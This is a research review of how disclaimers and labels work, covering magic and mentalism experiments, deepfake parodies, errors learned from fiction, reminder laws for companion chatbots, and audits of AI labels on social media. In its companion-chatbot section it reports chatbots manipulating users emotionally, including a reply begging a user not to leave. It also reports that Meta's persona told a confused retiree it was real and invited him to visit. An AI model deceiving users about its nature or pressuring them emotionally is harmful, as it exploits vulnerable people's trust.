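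Lan, Mohr and colleagues, in *Fake science*, tested an act of this kind in 2018 on 90 students at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A lecturer hid a coin in one hand, and the performer named the correct hand four times out of four. He claimed to be using suggestion and reading her muscle movements and tiny facial expressions, but a conjuring device showed him where the coin was. Half of the students had read several times that he belonged to a magic association, and the other half that he belonged to a psychology association.

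Both groups explained the trick in the same way, most often as psychological skill. After the performance, students were much more confident that the performer had used the techniques he named (by 0.86 standard deviations) and more confident that people can use these techniques in other situations (by 0.38). The magic label didn't reduce either increase.

This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. With about 45 students in each group, Lan and colleagues could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. The lecturer had also told everyone that the experiment was about "mental magic", so the psychology group received a partial label too. The larger problem is that a magician can also study facial expressions, so even students who fully believed the label, which said the performer belonged to a magic association, had no reason to doubt his explanation.

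Gronchi and colleagues tested whether people accept such explanations only because they can't think of a better one. They showed Italian students a video in which a mentalist asks a chess grandmaster to choose a piece from a board. The grandmaster picks a white bishop, and all the other pieces turn out to be stuck down. The students then chose between two explanations: a physical mechanism, such as magnets or glue, or advanced psychological manipulation of the grandmaster's choice. Of the 201 psychology students, 183 (91%) chose psychological manipulation, as did 57% of the engineering and architecture students.

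Psychology students have a professional interest in believing that psychology is powerful, which may explain some of the gap. But even the 57% had been offered glue as an explanation and rejected it. In a further experiment, Gronchi and colleagues filmed the same card tricks with two different scripts. Most viewers gave a workable physical explanation when the performer talked about the magical properties of cards, but they were significantly less likely to do so when he talked about reading minds. No label in the chess and card experiments warned viewers that the mind reading was false, so the results don't show how well one would work. They do show that viewers readily believe a false explanation that sounds scientific, which a label would have to overcome.

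### Naming the category and naming the methods

In experiments published in 2022, Kuhn and colleagues went further by comparing two kinds of label. In the first experiment, 225 prospective students visiting Goldsmiths, University of London, mostly about 17 years old, began by rating their agreement with statements such as "It is possible to communicate with the dead" from 1 to 7.

The experimenter then told all the participants that the university's researchers had tested many supposed psychics and nearly all had failed, but that Cyril had passed eight tests out of ten, which was better than chance. Each participant then turned a page in their booklet and read one of three randomly assigned texts.

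One group read only that they should wait for instructions. A second group read a general warning that Cyril was "not a real psychic but a professional magician" and summarised it in their own words. The third group read a specific warning, which also named his methods: accomplices, "cold reading" (vague statements that fit almost anyone) and an electronic dice that secretly sent him its result.

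Cyril came in and talked about his psychic gift. He said he didn't perform for money and was keen for scientists to evaluate him. Five volunteers each chose a colour on the dice, and he named four correctly, getting one wrong on purpose to seem more realistic. He then pretended to contact the dead father of a young woman in the audience, an accomplice, who grew more and more emotional. He guessed that the father's name was Zack, when it was Jack. He ended by telling her that her father was proud of her and would always look after her.

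Afterwards, participants rated how far psychic powers and trickery explained the performance, then answered the questions about their beliefs again. The table gives the results in points on the seven-point scales, using the midpoint of each range that Kuhn and colleagues report.

| | No warning | General warning ("a magician") | Specific warning (methods named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in psychic beliefs after the show | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
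| Psychic powers as the explanation, compared with no warning | – | 0.5 lower | 1.2 lower |
| Trickery as the explanation, compared with no warning | – | 1.0 higher | 1.0 higher |

People who knew only that Cyril was a magician still believed somewhat more in psychic powers afterwards, though their rise narrowly missed statistical significance once Kuhn and colleagues had corrected for running three tests. People who knew his methods showed no significant rise. The experiment shows clearly that naming the methods is better than giving no warning, but only suggests that it is better than saying Cyril is a magician. A gap as wide as the one between 0.17 and 0.07 would arise by chance in about one experiment in four, and the difference between the two groups' ratings of psychic powers was not significant either.

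The last row of the table is the most informative because it shows that the two warnings made people equally ready to call the performance a trick. Readers of the general warning had therefore understood and largely believed it, but many of them also kept the psychic explanation.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that this happens because "he is a magician" doesn't explain how he knew the name of a dead man. Whatever the trick leaves unexplained counts in favour of the other explanation. Some invented numbers show how this could work even for a careful viewer. Suppose that the viewer is 95% sure beforehand that Cyril is an ordinary magician, and thinks a real psychic would have a four-in-five chance of getting the father's details right. If the viewer can't imagine a trick that would produce those details, they may give a magician only one chance in ten. After the performance, the probability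 that Cyril is psychic is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

which is six times what it was before. A viewer who knows that the young woman is an accomplice expects a magician to get the details right every time, so the 0.1 becomes 1 and the probability falls to about 0.04. Both viewers believed the label equally, and both reasoned correctly from what they knew.

### The introduction that contradicted the warning

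The participants who read that Cyril was a magician had just heard a member of the university's staff describe him as a promising psychic. Soon afterwards, Cyril told them the same. The printed warning was the only true statement about him they received before the show, and it came from the same people who had made the false ones. Mohr and colleagues used nearly the same speech, as did Lesaffre's 2018 experiments.

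The general warning's weak effect is therefore not clear evidence that people ignore disclaimers they believe. A participant who gave some weight to the experimenter's word, and so thought that Cyril might be psychic after all, was choosing between two statements from one source. At a magic show, the magician, the poster and the theatre all present the act as tricks, so the experiment is a poor guide to the effect of a label that nobody contradicts. It is a better guide to a psychic's stage show with "for entertainment only" on the tickets, or to an advertisement whose small print denies the headline.

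The contradiction between the speech and the printed page suggests a second reason why naming the methods might have helped. Details such as the electronic dice are hard to invent, so they may have persuaded participants that the page was the true account and the speech was a cover story. The specific warning would then have been more believable as well as more complete. To separate the effects of believability and completeness, experimenters would have to drop the speech or give some participants a detailed but wrong account of the methods.

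Benassi and Singer's classes avoided this contradiction, because the teacher who introduced Reynolds as a conjuror had not previously called him psychic. Most of those students still considered a psychic explanation, so the contradiction can't be the only reason such labels fail.

### Explaining the trick afterwards

In Kuhn's second experiment, 125 psychology students watched Cyril's act, about half of them after reading the specific warning. The performer and the experimenter then told everyone that the act was fake and explained some of the methods, including the accomplice. The audience gasped and laughed. Belief in psychic powers fell sharply, by a similar amount whether or not people had read the warning. It was still lower a week later among the 78 students who answered again.

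Kuhn and colleagues hadn't asked these students about their beliefs before the show, so the fall in belief may only have returned them to where they started. Students in an introductory psychology course who knew that the session was about magic and deception were also likely to accept the explanation.

Morris's *Believing in ESP*, a 1980 account of his own classes at Southern Illinois University, suggests that belief in extrasensory perception (ESP), such as telepathy, can fall further. He introduced a colleague as an ESP expert, and the colleague had students telephone a "Mr Black", who told them which card the class had picked. The name was a code in which B stood for two and the final K for clubs. Among 39 students who had just seen the show, belief in ESP averaged 5.72 on an eight-point scale. After Morris admitted the hoax and gave a 50-minute lecture against ESP, the average was 2.6,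 far below the 4.64 for 200 students who took no part.

The lecture may have caused much of the students' scepticism, and Morris's figures for that class don't separate its effect from that of the confession. He also deliberately left one of the three tricks unexplained, telling students that being unable to explain something doesn't make it supernatural. The students were still sceptical, which suggests that people don't need every trick explained once they have seen how one works. Singer and Benassi, by contrast, reported that hardly any of their students changed their minds, however much explanation they received. Morris's public confession and long lecture may account for much of the difference.

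Explanations help some audiences less. Lan and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Eugene Subbotsky made a magic spell seem to burn and scratch a stamp in front of children aged nine or younger. Most of the older children had denied beforehand that magic was real, and most then changed their minds. When they learned how the trick worked, the older children became sceptical again. The younger ones still believed in magic, although they knew that this event was a trick.

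Morris also asked some students, after the lecture, how strongly they had believed in ESP an hour earlier. One group's belief score had fallen from 5.83 to 3.23, but the group remembered its earlier belief as 4.18. If people generally forget how strongly they believed a fake, surveys that ask viewers whether a fake ever influenced them will undercount those who were influenced.

### Deepfake parodies of politicians

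A parody's audience, unlike a medium's, can usually see the joke, so a label may only confirm what they suspect. Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it’s a deepfake*, tested this in two experiments with 2,808 Americans. Participants watched deepfake parodies in which politicians took opposing positions on climate change, and some saw a disclaimer about AI before the video.

The disclaimer significantly affected how well viewers understood the parody and whether they recognised it as one. Lu and Yuan then traced the links from understanding and recognition to enjoying the clip, discounting it as not serious, and silently arguing against it. These three reactions were related in different ways to viewers' support for climate policy and their willingness to share the clip.

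The evidence is strongest for the first link, because Lu and Yuan randomly decided who saw the disclaimer. The later links are correlations, because the researchers couldn't randomly decide who recognised the parody or enjoyed it. People who get the joke may know more about politics, and people who enjoy it may already agree with it. These correlations therefore don't show that recognising the parody caused the enjoyment or changed anyone's opinion of the policy.

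The design still has an advantage over a single measure of persuasion, because one label can have opposing effects. A viewer who gets the joke because of the label may enjoy the clip more and send it to friends, but may also dismiss its message as a joke. An experiment that measured only policy support could find no overall effect and miss both effects.

Viewers who recognise a parody may still think less of the politician afterwards. In Hameleers's experiment, Dutch and American viewers mostly doubted the fake speeches but still thought less of the speakers. Those clips weren't jokes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recognised parody has the same effect. But any such effect would matter to the politician, however much the law protects the parodist.

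### Facts that readers take from fiction

A novel carries one of the clearest labels there is, and most readers accept that the story is invented. But people also learn facts about the world from novels and films, and many of those facts are right. Kuhn and colleagues point out that most of what people outside the United States know about Thanksgiving comes from American films, and Americans do typically eat turkey at Thanksgiving.

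In 2003, Marsh, Meade and Roediger gave people obviously fictional stories that contained factual errors, and later a general-knowledge quiz. People used the errors from the stories as answers, even where these contradicted common knowledge. In 2006, Marsh and Fazio found that warning people beforehand didn't reduce the number of errors they picked up. In 2011, Eslick, Fazio and Marsh told readers that fiction writers often take liberties with facts to make a story flow better. Readers still believed some of the errors, even when the researchers had pointed them out in the text.

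The general warnings failed because the word "fiction" applies to a story as a whole and doesn't identify which details are invented. A reader who knows that a story is invented still has to decide whether a capital city or historical date in it is real. Most of these details are true, because authors need a believable background, so assuming that they are true is a sensible habit. Lan's label had the same limitation, because students who knew that they were watching a magician didn't know whether his facial expressions were part of the trick or the real method behind it.

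This doesn't explain as easily why highlighting the errors failed, because those readers knew which details were wrong. They may have remembered the details and forgotten the corrections, as in the source-confusion explanation of the continued influence effect. The errors are also mostly trivial. Wrong quiz answers show that people absorb background facts from a story, but not that a labelled story can convince them that a real person committed a crime.

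### What the audience has to believe

Whether a label can be both honest and complete depends on what the audience is enjoying. People who watch a conjuror saw someone in half don't think he has done it. They enjoy wondering how he created the illusion, so knowing that it is a trick doesn't spoil their fun and may even be necessary for it. According to an essay for The NESS (2019), a sceptics' organisation, magicians such as James Randi and Banachek have been completely open about using trickery without becoming any less entertaining.

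A mentalist has more to lose from disclosure. Gronchi and colleagues observe that merely revealing the word a spectator has written down makes the feat look trivial. The mentalist has to study the spectator's eyes and ask probing questions, because the false explanation these suggest makes the trick impressive. Part of the act's value therefore falls in B, the part of a product's appeal that depends on a false belief. Lan and colleagues found that the label "magician" does not change that belief, so the mentalist can display the label freely. A label that named the device in the coin trick would remove the belief and spoil the act.

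Naming the methods would spoil a magician's act for a different reason. His audience believes nothing false, but it enjoys the mystery, and the explanation ends that. Hardly any performer would therefore print on a ticket the warning that worked best in Kuhn's experiment. Explaining the trick afterwards does less harm, and the laughter in Kuhn's second experiment suggests that an audience can enjoy this too, but a magician who does the same act every night can't do it for long.

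Parodists and novelists could disclose far more than a label such as "parody" or "fiction" with almost no harm to their work. A viewer who learns that an impressionist voiced the politician and software generated the face can still laugh at the joke. Historical novelists sometimes add a note at the end listing what they made up, and readers are often glad of it.

It is less clear how much a method label would help with a serious deepfake. "AI-generated" already explains how a video can show a confession that never happened, whereas "He is a magician" doesn't explain how he knew about the dead father. Clark and Lewandowsky's warned viewers also read a short explanation of deepfakes, and about half still relied on the clip. If false beliefs persisted only because of unexplained details, that warning should have worked nearly as well as exposing Cyril's methods did. Some of the clip's remaining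 influence may come from alief.

A label might work better if it also explained why someone made the clip, as in the warnings that Spearing and colleagues suggest testing. Kuhn and colleagues cite an encouraging 1997 experiment by Fein and others, in which people found it easier to disregard inadmissible evidence when they had reason to suspect the motives of the prosecutor who presented it. To add such an explanation, a platform would need to know who made a clip and why, and software that detects AI-generated video can't determine either.

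## Companion chatbots whose users know they are machines

Most regular users of companion chatbots know that they are talking to software, but many grow attached to it, and some talk to the same companion for years. Lawmakers in New York and California fear that users will come to depend on these programs, and now require companies to remind at least some users that they aren't talking to a human. Researchers disagree about whether the reminders help, and have hardly tested them.

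### Where the appeal comes from

Replika, which launched in 2017, is one of the best-known companion chatbots. Users give it a name and a face and choose whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner. The program stores details from conversations and brings them up in later ones. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika had more than 30 million users by August 2024.

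*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, finds that the chatbots' stored memories help users feel that they are talking to the same being each time. It can therefore hurt when the program forgets. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users confided more and more in their companions, partly because the chatbot remembered them and seemed not to judge them, although many of these users distrusted the company that ran it.

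Companions produce sentences that would normally come only from a person. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) gives examples such as "I remember" and "Ouch!", along with pauses that imitate typing. Replika chatbots regularly declare their love for users, and a Meta chatbot once claimed in a Facebook group to have a gifted and disabled child. An experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used replies that imitated the style of popular companion apps. One reply to a user saying goodbye was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

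Friendly chats with an AI can change how people see the technology within days. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people rated technology's empathy at 67.8 after five days of such chats, compared with 51.6 after a period of journaling. Their trust in chatbots did not change.

A notice at the top of the screen or under the companion's name tells users that they are talking to an AI. This contradicts less of the conversation than it seems to, because a user can accept that the companion is a machine and still believe that it loves them. New York's reminder addresses both beliefs, because according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, it must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion".

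### What users say they believe

Manoli and colleagues surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.62 out of 10, compared with 2.44 for ChatGPT users. But when asked how much they saw it as a person, Replika users gave an average of only 3.49 out of 7.

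Replika users were more likely than ChatGPT users to think that some AI was already sentient, meaning that it could have good and bad experiences (27.2% compared with 8.9%). They were also less likely to think that AI never would be (16.5% compared with 32.7%). The words "You are talking to an AI" do not contradict anything that the Replika users who thought some AI was already sentient believe about the relationship.

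Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 15 users of each chatbot. One divorced man of 52 called himself "married" to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with her, but he also called their world "make-believe" and said he wasn't ready to believe she had thoughts and emotions. About half of the Replika users thought their chatbots had genuine human qualities, and the others were unsure. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for strong attachment to a chatbot that the user doesn't fully recognize as a person. They found it among ChatGPT users too. One doubted that the program was alive but hesitated to delete it because that would feel like "killing it".

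Some users like their companion partly because it is a machine. A woman whose disability keeps her mostly at home valued her Replika because "It's probably not going to reject me." Another woman quarrelled with hers, regretted it and erased the conversation from its memory. For these users, a notice that the companion isn't human describes part of its appeal. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as "programmed" but did not dismiss it entirely.

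These interviews show that some people love a companion even though they know it is a machine, but they can't show that this knowledge makes no difference. Manoli and colleagues recruited only heavy users, which excluded anyone who tried a companion, remembered that it was software and lost interest.

*Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) compared 82 Replika users with 135 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who did not use companion chatbots, in early 2023. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, users rated the relationship's effect on their social interactions at 5.16 and on their self-esteem at 5.57. Non-users, asked to imagine having a Replika, predicted 3.86 and 4.15. Users also rated the chatbot as more conscious than non-users did (4.00 against 3.01).

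Users who found their Replika more humanlike tended to report more benefit, and how humanlike they found it accounted for about 26% of the variation in reported benefits. If a companion helps because it seems human, a reminder that made it seem less human would also make it less helpful. But Guingrich and Graziano point out that the cause may run the other way, since people with greater social needs may be more inclined to see a program as humanlike. They also recruited users through a Replika forum, which is likely to attract satisfied customers.

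*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports less favourable results. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play games for three weeks. On average, Replika had no significant effect on their social lives. People who were keener to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. The trial is a poor guide to the effects of using a companion of one's choice for several years, but random assignment avoids the bias that comes from studying satisfied customers.

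### The argument against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made the best-known argument against reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The paper draws on other people's studies. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises it.

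They argue that the laws are based on the mistaken idea that people become dependent on a chatbot because they forget it is a machine. Several studies have found that users who are attached to their companion know it isn't human. Laestadius therefore thinks it would be a mistake to expect much from reminders for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

The evidence supports their premise better than their conclusion. People can know something without having it in mind when they make a judgement, like the readers of fund advertisements who needed reminding how many funds the company ran. Similarly, Manoli and colleagues' interviewees said that conversations felt real in the moment, and that they recognised only on reflection that the feeling could not be mutual. A reminder might prompt that reflection.

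Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots because they expect that a machine won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding makes people feel closer. This effect is plausible for a new user who is unsure how private the conversation is. It is less plausible for someone who has confided in the program for a year, because the reminder gives them no new reason to confide if it adds nothing to what they know.

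Their concern about distress is more persuasive. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. Some users feel this sadness unprompted. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". One of Guingrich and Graziano's users said time with her chatbot reminded her of human contact she missed. If a user has nobody else, a message saying that the companion isn't a person could make them feel more alone. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises the same concern, along with the question of what repeated reminders achieve if most people don't see chatbots as companions anyway.

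Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's most serious worry is that reminding a suicidal user that the chatbot isn't human might lead them to think of dying as a way to join it. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo also told Higley about two teenagers who had died and had both written in notebooks about "shifting" to another reality, though she said it was unclear whether that interest had led to risky chatbot use. These cases are a reason to word reminders carefully, but they can't show how a reminder would affect a suicidal user.

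When a user is in crisis, the chatbot's replies may matter much more than any label. The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a test in which experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

### The argument for reminders

The argument against reminders applies to people who knowingly chose a machine, but not everyone who talks to a companion did. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2020 study in which Garg and Sengupta interviewed 18 families who had a Google Home smart speaker. The children were more likely than the adults to see the device as a family member. They also thought it could think and feel, and those aged five to seven grew attached to it. A five-year-old may not know what "I'm an AI" rules out, so a reminder for children has to explain that the program has no feelings.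 Teenagers understand the term better, but they have less experience of relationships than adults to compare the companion with.

Some adults are also confused about what they are talking to. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation (Horwitz, 2025), describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had a stroke in 2017. He had recently become confused and got lost near his home, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. Early in 2025 he began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta.

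A notice above the conversation read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed in small type under the name, beside a profile picture with a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. The messages became romantic, and Wongbandue asked several times whether Billie was real. One reply was "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" The chatbot then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

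On 25 March he set out to visit her, although his family tried to stop him. He fell in the dark on the way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it allowed chatbots to tell users they were real people. Its internal rules did not restrict such claims or proposals to meet. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found Meta's personas still suggesting dates and telling users they were real.

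Horwitz's account rests on the transcript, an internal Meta document and interviews with the family, so the evidence of what the chatbot wrote is strong. Nobody can know whether Wongbandue read the notice. Even if he did, it told him only that AI had generated the messages, and a confused reader could think a real woman was using AI to write them. But his repeated question shows he had doubts, and a truthful answer would have addressed them directly. His daughter Julie thought he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

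A timed reminder would have protected him less. The whole transcript is about a thousand words long, so a notice every three hours, as New York requires, might never have appeared after the one he received at the start. For a user like him, it matters more that the chatbot never claims to be human, especially when someone asks. Such a rule would barely affect users who know they are talking to a machine, since they aren't asking.

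The case for reminding users who already know they are talking to a machine is more tentative. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), a study of real conversations between users and companions, finds that emotionally responsive chatbots can deepen attachment and might displace human relationships. It recommends pauses, real-time moderation and reminders that the companion is artificial. These proposals are reasonable, since a short interruption might help an absorbed user stop, but the researchers did not test any of them.

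Supporters and critics of reminders are therefore often talking about different people. A company can't easily tell a confused newcomer from a lonely regular who knows what the program is, so a uniform rule gives both the same reminder, which protects the newcomer but may sadden the regular. Nobody has measured how many people of each kind use companions, or how much each gains or loses.

### What experiments on AI labels can settle

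Several experiments have found that people feel less understood when they think a reply came from AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024). Participants wrote about a difficult situation in their lives and received a reply from either a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. The AI replies made participants feel more heard than the human replies did, but participants rated any reply lower when it was labeled as AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that participants felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate, so the advantage of the AI replies and the penalty for the AI label roughly cancelled out.

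In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people also rated the same medical advice 0.27 standard deviations lower on empathy when they thought AI had written it.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 492 students in total. Each student spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to questions with a partner, whose answers either students or a language model had written beforehand. When students thought their partner was human, the model's answers to personal questions made them feel closer than the human answers did, apparently because the model's characters disclosed more about themselves. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close than those who thought their partner was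 human, but they still felt closer to their partner than before the exchange.

This is the best experimental evidence that a label can weaken attachment. But it measures the difference between believing a partner is human and believing it is an AI at a first meeting, and a Replika user has long known that the companion is an AI. In the model of what a label costs the seller, the experiment measures B, the appeal that depends on a false belief, while the appeal that remains for a knowing user is mostly R. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health difficulties, who are among those the reminder laws are meant to protect.

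People who know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot can still value its replies. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose repeatedly between a human and an AI as a source of comfort. Participants mostly chose the human, but they rated the AI's replies higher when they did pick it. Some of that gap may reflect which participants picked the AI and when, but the result fits the interviews, in which users preferred human company in principle and still found the chatbot comforting.

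The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to showing what a notice adds for users who already know they are talking to a machine. Its 1,500 participants discussed public policy with a chatbot. In the group that saw no AI label, 98% knew at the end that they had been talking to a chatbot, so there were almost no mistaken beliefs for a label to correct. Nearly 30% of that group also remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there, which suggests that people's memories of whether they saw a notice are unreliable. Telling participants that the chatbot was meant to persuade them did reduce its persuasive effect.

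No published randomised trial seems to have compared companion users who receive periodic reminders with users who receive none. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, show that such a trial is feasible. They followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness and emotional dependence, but they varied the chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation instead of reminders. A two-group trial of that size could reliably detect an effect of about 0.18 standard deviations on loneliness. It would be far too small to show whether reminders raise or lower the risk of suicide, the worst harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

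### When to remind people, and of what

An opinion article in Tech Policy Press suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt users in those conversations, and want researchers to find out when to pause them. The two proposals conflict, but each has a sensible reason, since attachment and distress are both strongest in intimate conversations.

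Fang and colleagues found that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower emotional dependence, compared with conversations on any topic the user liked. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. A reminder that the chatbot is a machine could therefore miss some of the most dependent users if it appears only during intimate conversations.

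The content of the notice may matter more than its timing. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that disclosure rules address harm within a single conversation, while dependence builds up over many. It proposes that chatbots show people how their use is changing over time. Most users would learn something new from a message such as "You have talked to this companion for 40 hours this month, up from 12 in March", but not from "This is an AI". That proposal is also untested, and a lonely user might find the figure as painful as the standard reminder.

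Luria proposes changing the chatbot instead of the notice. She argues that a chatbot can give emotional support without lines like "I also feel that way sometimes", and that companies should remove such pretences by default. This would address the source of the contradiction, but it would cost companies much more than a notice does, because users come for the affection. Horwitz reports, citing two people familiar with the meetings, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained to managers that safety restrictions had made the company's chatbots boring.

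Changing a companion chatbot can also harm its users. When Replika's owner removed erotic content in 2023, after Italian regulators raised concerns about children, some users felt that their companion's personality had changed, and others felt as if they had been through a real break-up. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that a measure meant to protect children harmed a different vulnerable group. Companies could avoid much of that harm by designing new companions with fewer pretences, before users grow attached to them.

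## What happens to labels on social media platforms

The company that runs a companion chatbot can show every user a notice, but a deepfake on social media carries an AI label only if the uploader adds one or the platform's software recognises the file and adds one. Experimenters put the label on the screen themselves, so researchers have to look at real posts to learn how often people scrolling through a feed are shown one.

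### The audit of August and September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues made the most thorough count so far. At the end of August 2026 they opened new accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and collected 150 posts for each of 20 search terms on each platform. Fifteen of the terms, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", were about elections, public security and similar subjects where a fake could do serious harm. The other five, such as "madewithai", were about AI itself. After they removed duplicates, posts from before August 2023 and some others, 10,722 posts with pictures or videos remained.

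Nobody knew which of these posts AI had made, so three of the researchers examined a random 500 by hand to find out how many labels were missing. Of these, 400 came from the high-risk searches and 100 from the AI searches. The researchers watched each post once at normal speed and judged it as someone with little experience of digital media would. They identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them in the high-risk searches.

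Only 14 of those 43 deepfakes (33%) carried the platform's AI label, whether added by the uploader or the platform. With so few posts, the true share could be between about 20% and 48%. In the invented example of the bribe clip, a label corrected about a quarter of viewers. If only a third of such clips carry a label, that share falls to about 8%.

The deepfakes in the sample, including those from the AI searches, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few reached huge audiences. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, only four had disappeared, and two of those had carried a label.

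The count probably misses the most convincing fakes, because the researchers called a post AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label. They also couldn't sample posts the platforms had already removed. Instagram had removed or demoted nearly all the posts it recorded as synthetic media in a public EU database of moderation decisions.

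The table shows how many posts in the full collection carried an AI label and how many of those labels a viewer could see without opening the post's description.

| Platform | Labelled, high-risk searches | Labelled, AI searches | Labels visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |

Of the posts that the researchers examined from high-risk searches, 11% were deepfakes and an average of 9% had a label, but only 3.5% were both. Most of the labels must therefore have been on other material, such as AI-made illustrations that nobody would take for a photograph. A viewer who saw many labels on such posts could easily overestimate how many of the deceptive posts the platform labels.

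### Changes since 2025

In June 2025 the non-profit AI Forensics examined popular search results on TikTok and Instagram. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) reports that 58% of the AI-made posts in its first TikTok collection, and 41% in its second, had no label. TikTok's own software had added only one of the labels found on TikTok, and uploaders had added the rest. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who reviewed the earlier audits, report that under a quarter of the AI-made posts on Instagram had a label. A second audit that August covered TikTok accounts that used AI to produce posts automatically. Uploaders had labelled 30% of the posts, TikTok had labelled 1%, and 12% mentioned AI in the caption.

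By August 2026, the platforms' software was adding most of the labels, and uploaders had added only 37% of those on TikTok and 42% of those on Instagram. This is the clearest change between the two years. Growth in the overall share of labelled posts is harder to measure because the auditors searched for different things, and AI Forensics counted a hashtag about AI as a label while Rijsbosch and colleagues did not.

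Upload tests are easier to compare. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used an empty account to post 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten AI tools. They added no labels and checked the posts after 24 hours. Earlier in 2026, Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a similar test with files from Meta's, Google's and OpenAI's tools. The last column of the table counts only the September uploads made with those three companies' tools.

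| Platform | Indicator's test | September test, all tools | September test, Meta, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | 3 of 5 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) | 1 of 2 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | 4 of 5 |

Instagram seems to have improved greatly within months. The evidence for the other platforms is weaker, since a single file could change YouTube's result from 50% to 0% or 100%.

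The four platforms labelled 61% of uploads overall, but that figure counts uploads of two files that had only a visible watermark and no machine-readable mark. Without those files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. So about a third of the uploads with standard marks got no label, even though the account had done nothing to hide the marks. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, which carried four kinds of mark, while every platform labelled Google's.

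### Hiding, carelessness and weak software

The model of what a seller loses by adding a label predicts that people will omit labels most often where the product depends most on a false belief. The audit seems to confirm this, because deepfakes in the high-risk searches carried labels much less often than deepfakes in the AI searches. The researchers found only one mention of AI in the captions of the high-risk deepfakes.

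However, this comparison favours the prediction, because someone who writes "madewithai" under a post has already disclosed how they made it, and a search for that term mostly finds people who don't mind disclosing. A fairer comparison is between deepfakes and other AI-made posts from the same high-risk searches. A person who posts an obvious cartoon of a flood has little reason to hide that AI drew it, so if hiding explained most of the missing labels, cartoons should carry labels much more often than deepfakes. The audit found no clear gap, though the numbers on each platform are too small to rule out a moderate one. Depending on the platform, between 20% and 50% of the AI-made posts from those searches disclosed their origin, and the range for deepfakes was the same.

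Uploaders who are open about using AI don't always label their videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kuipers in which only 38% of TikTok videos and 52% of YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags carried the platform's AI label. Some of the unlabeled videos may only have discussed AI, but many of their uploaders had presumably used it and said so in the hashtags. Some may have thought the hashtag was enough, since TikTok also accepts a clear caption as disclosure. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that someone meant to deceive.

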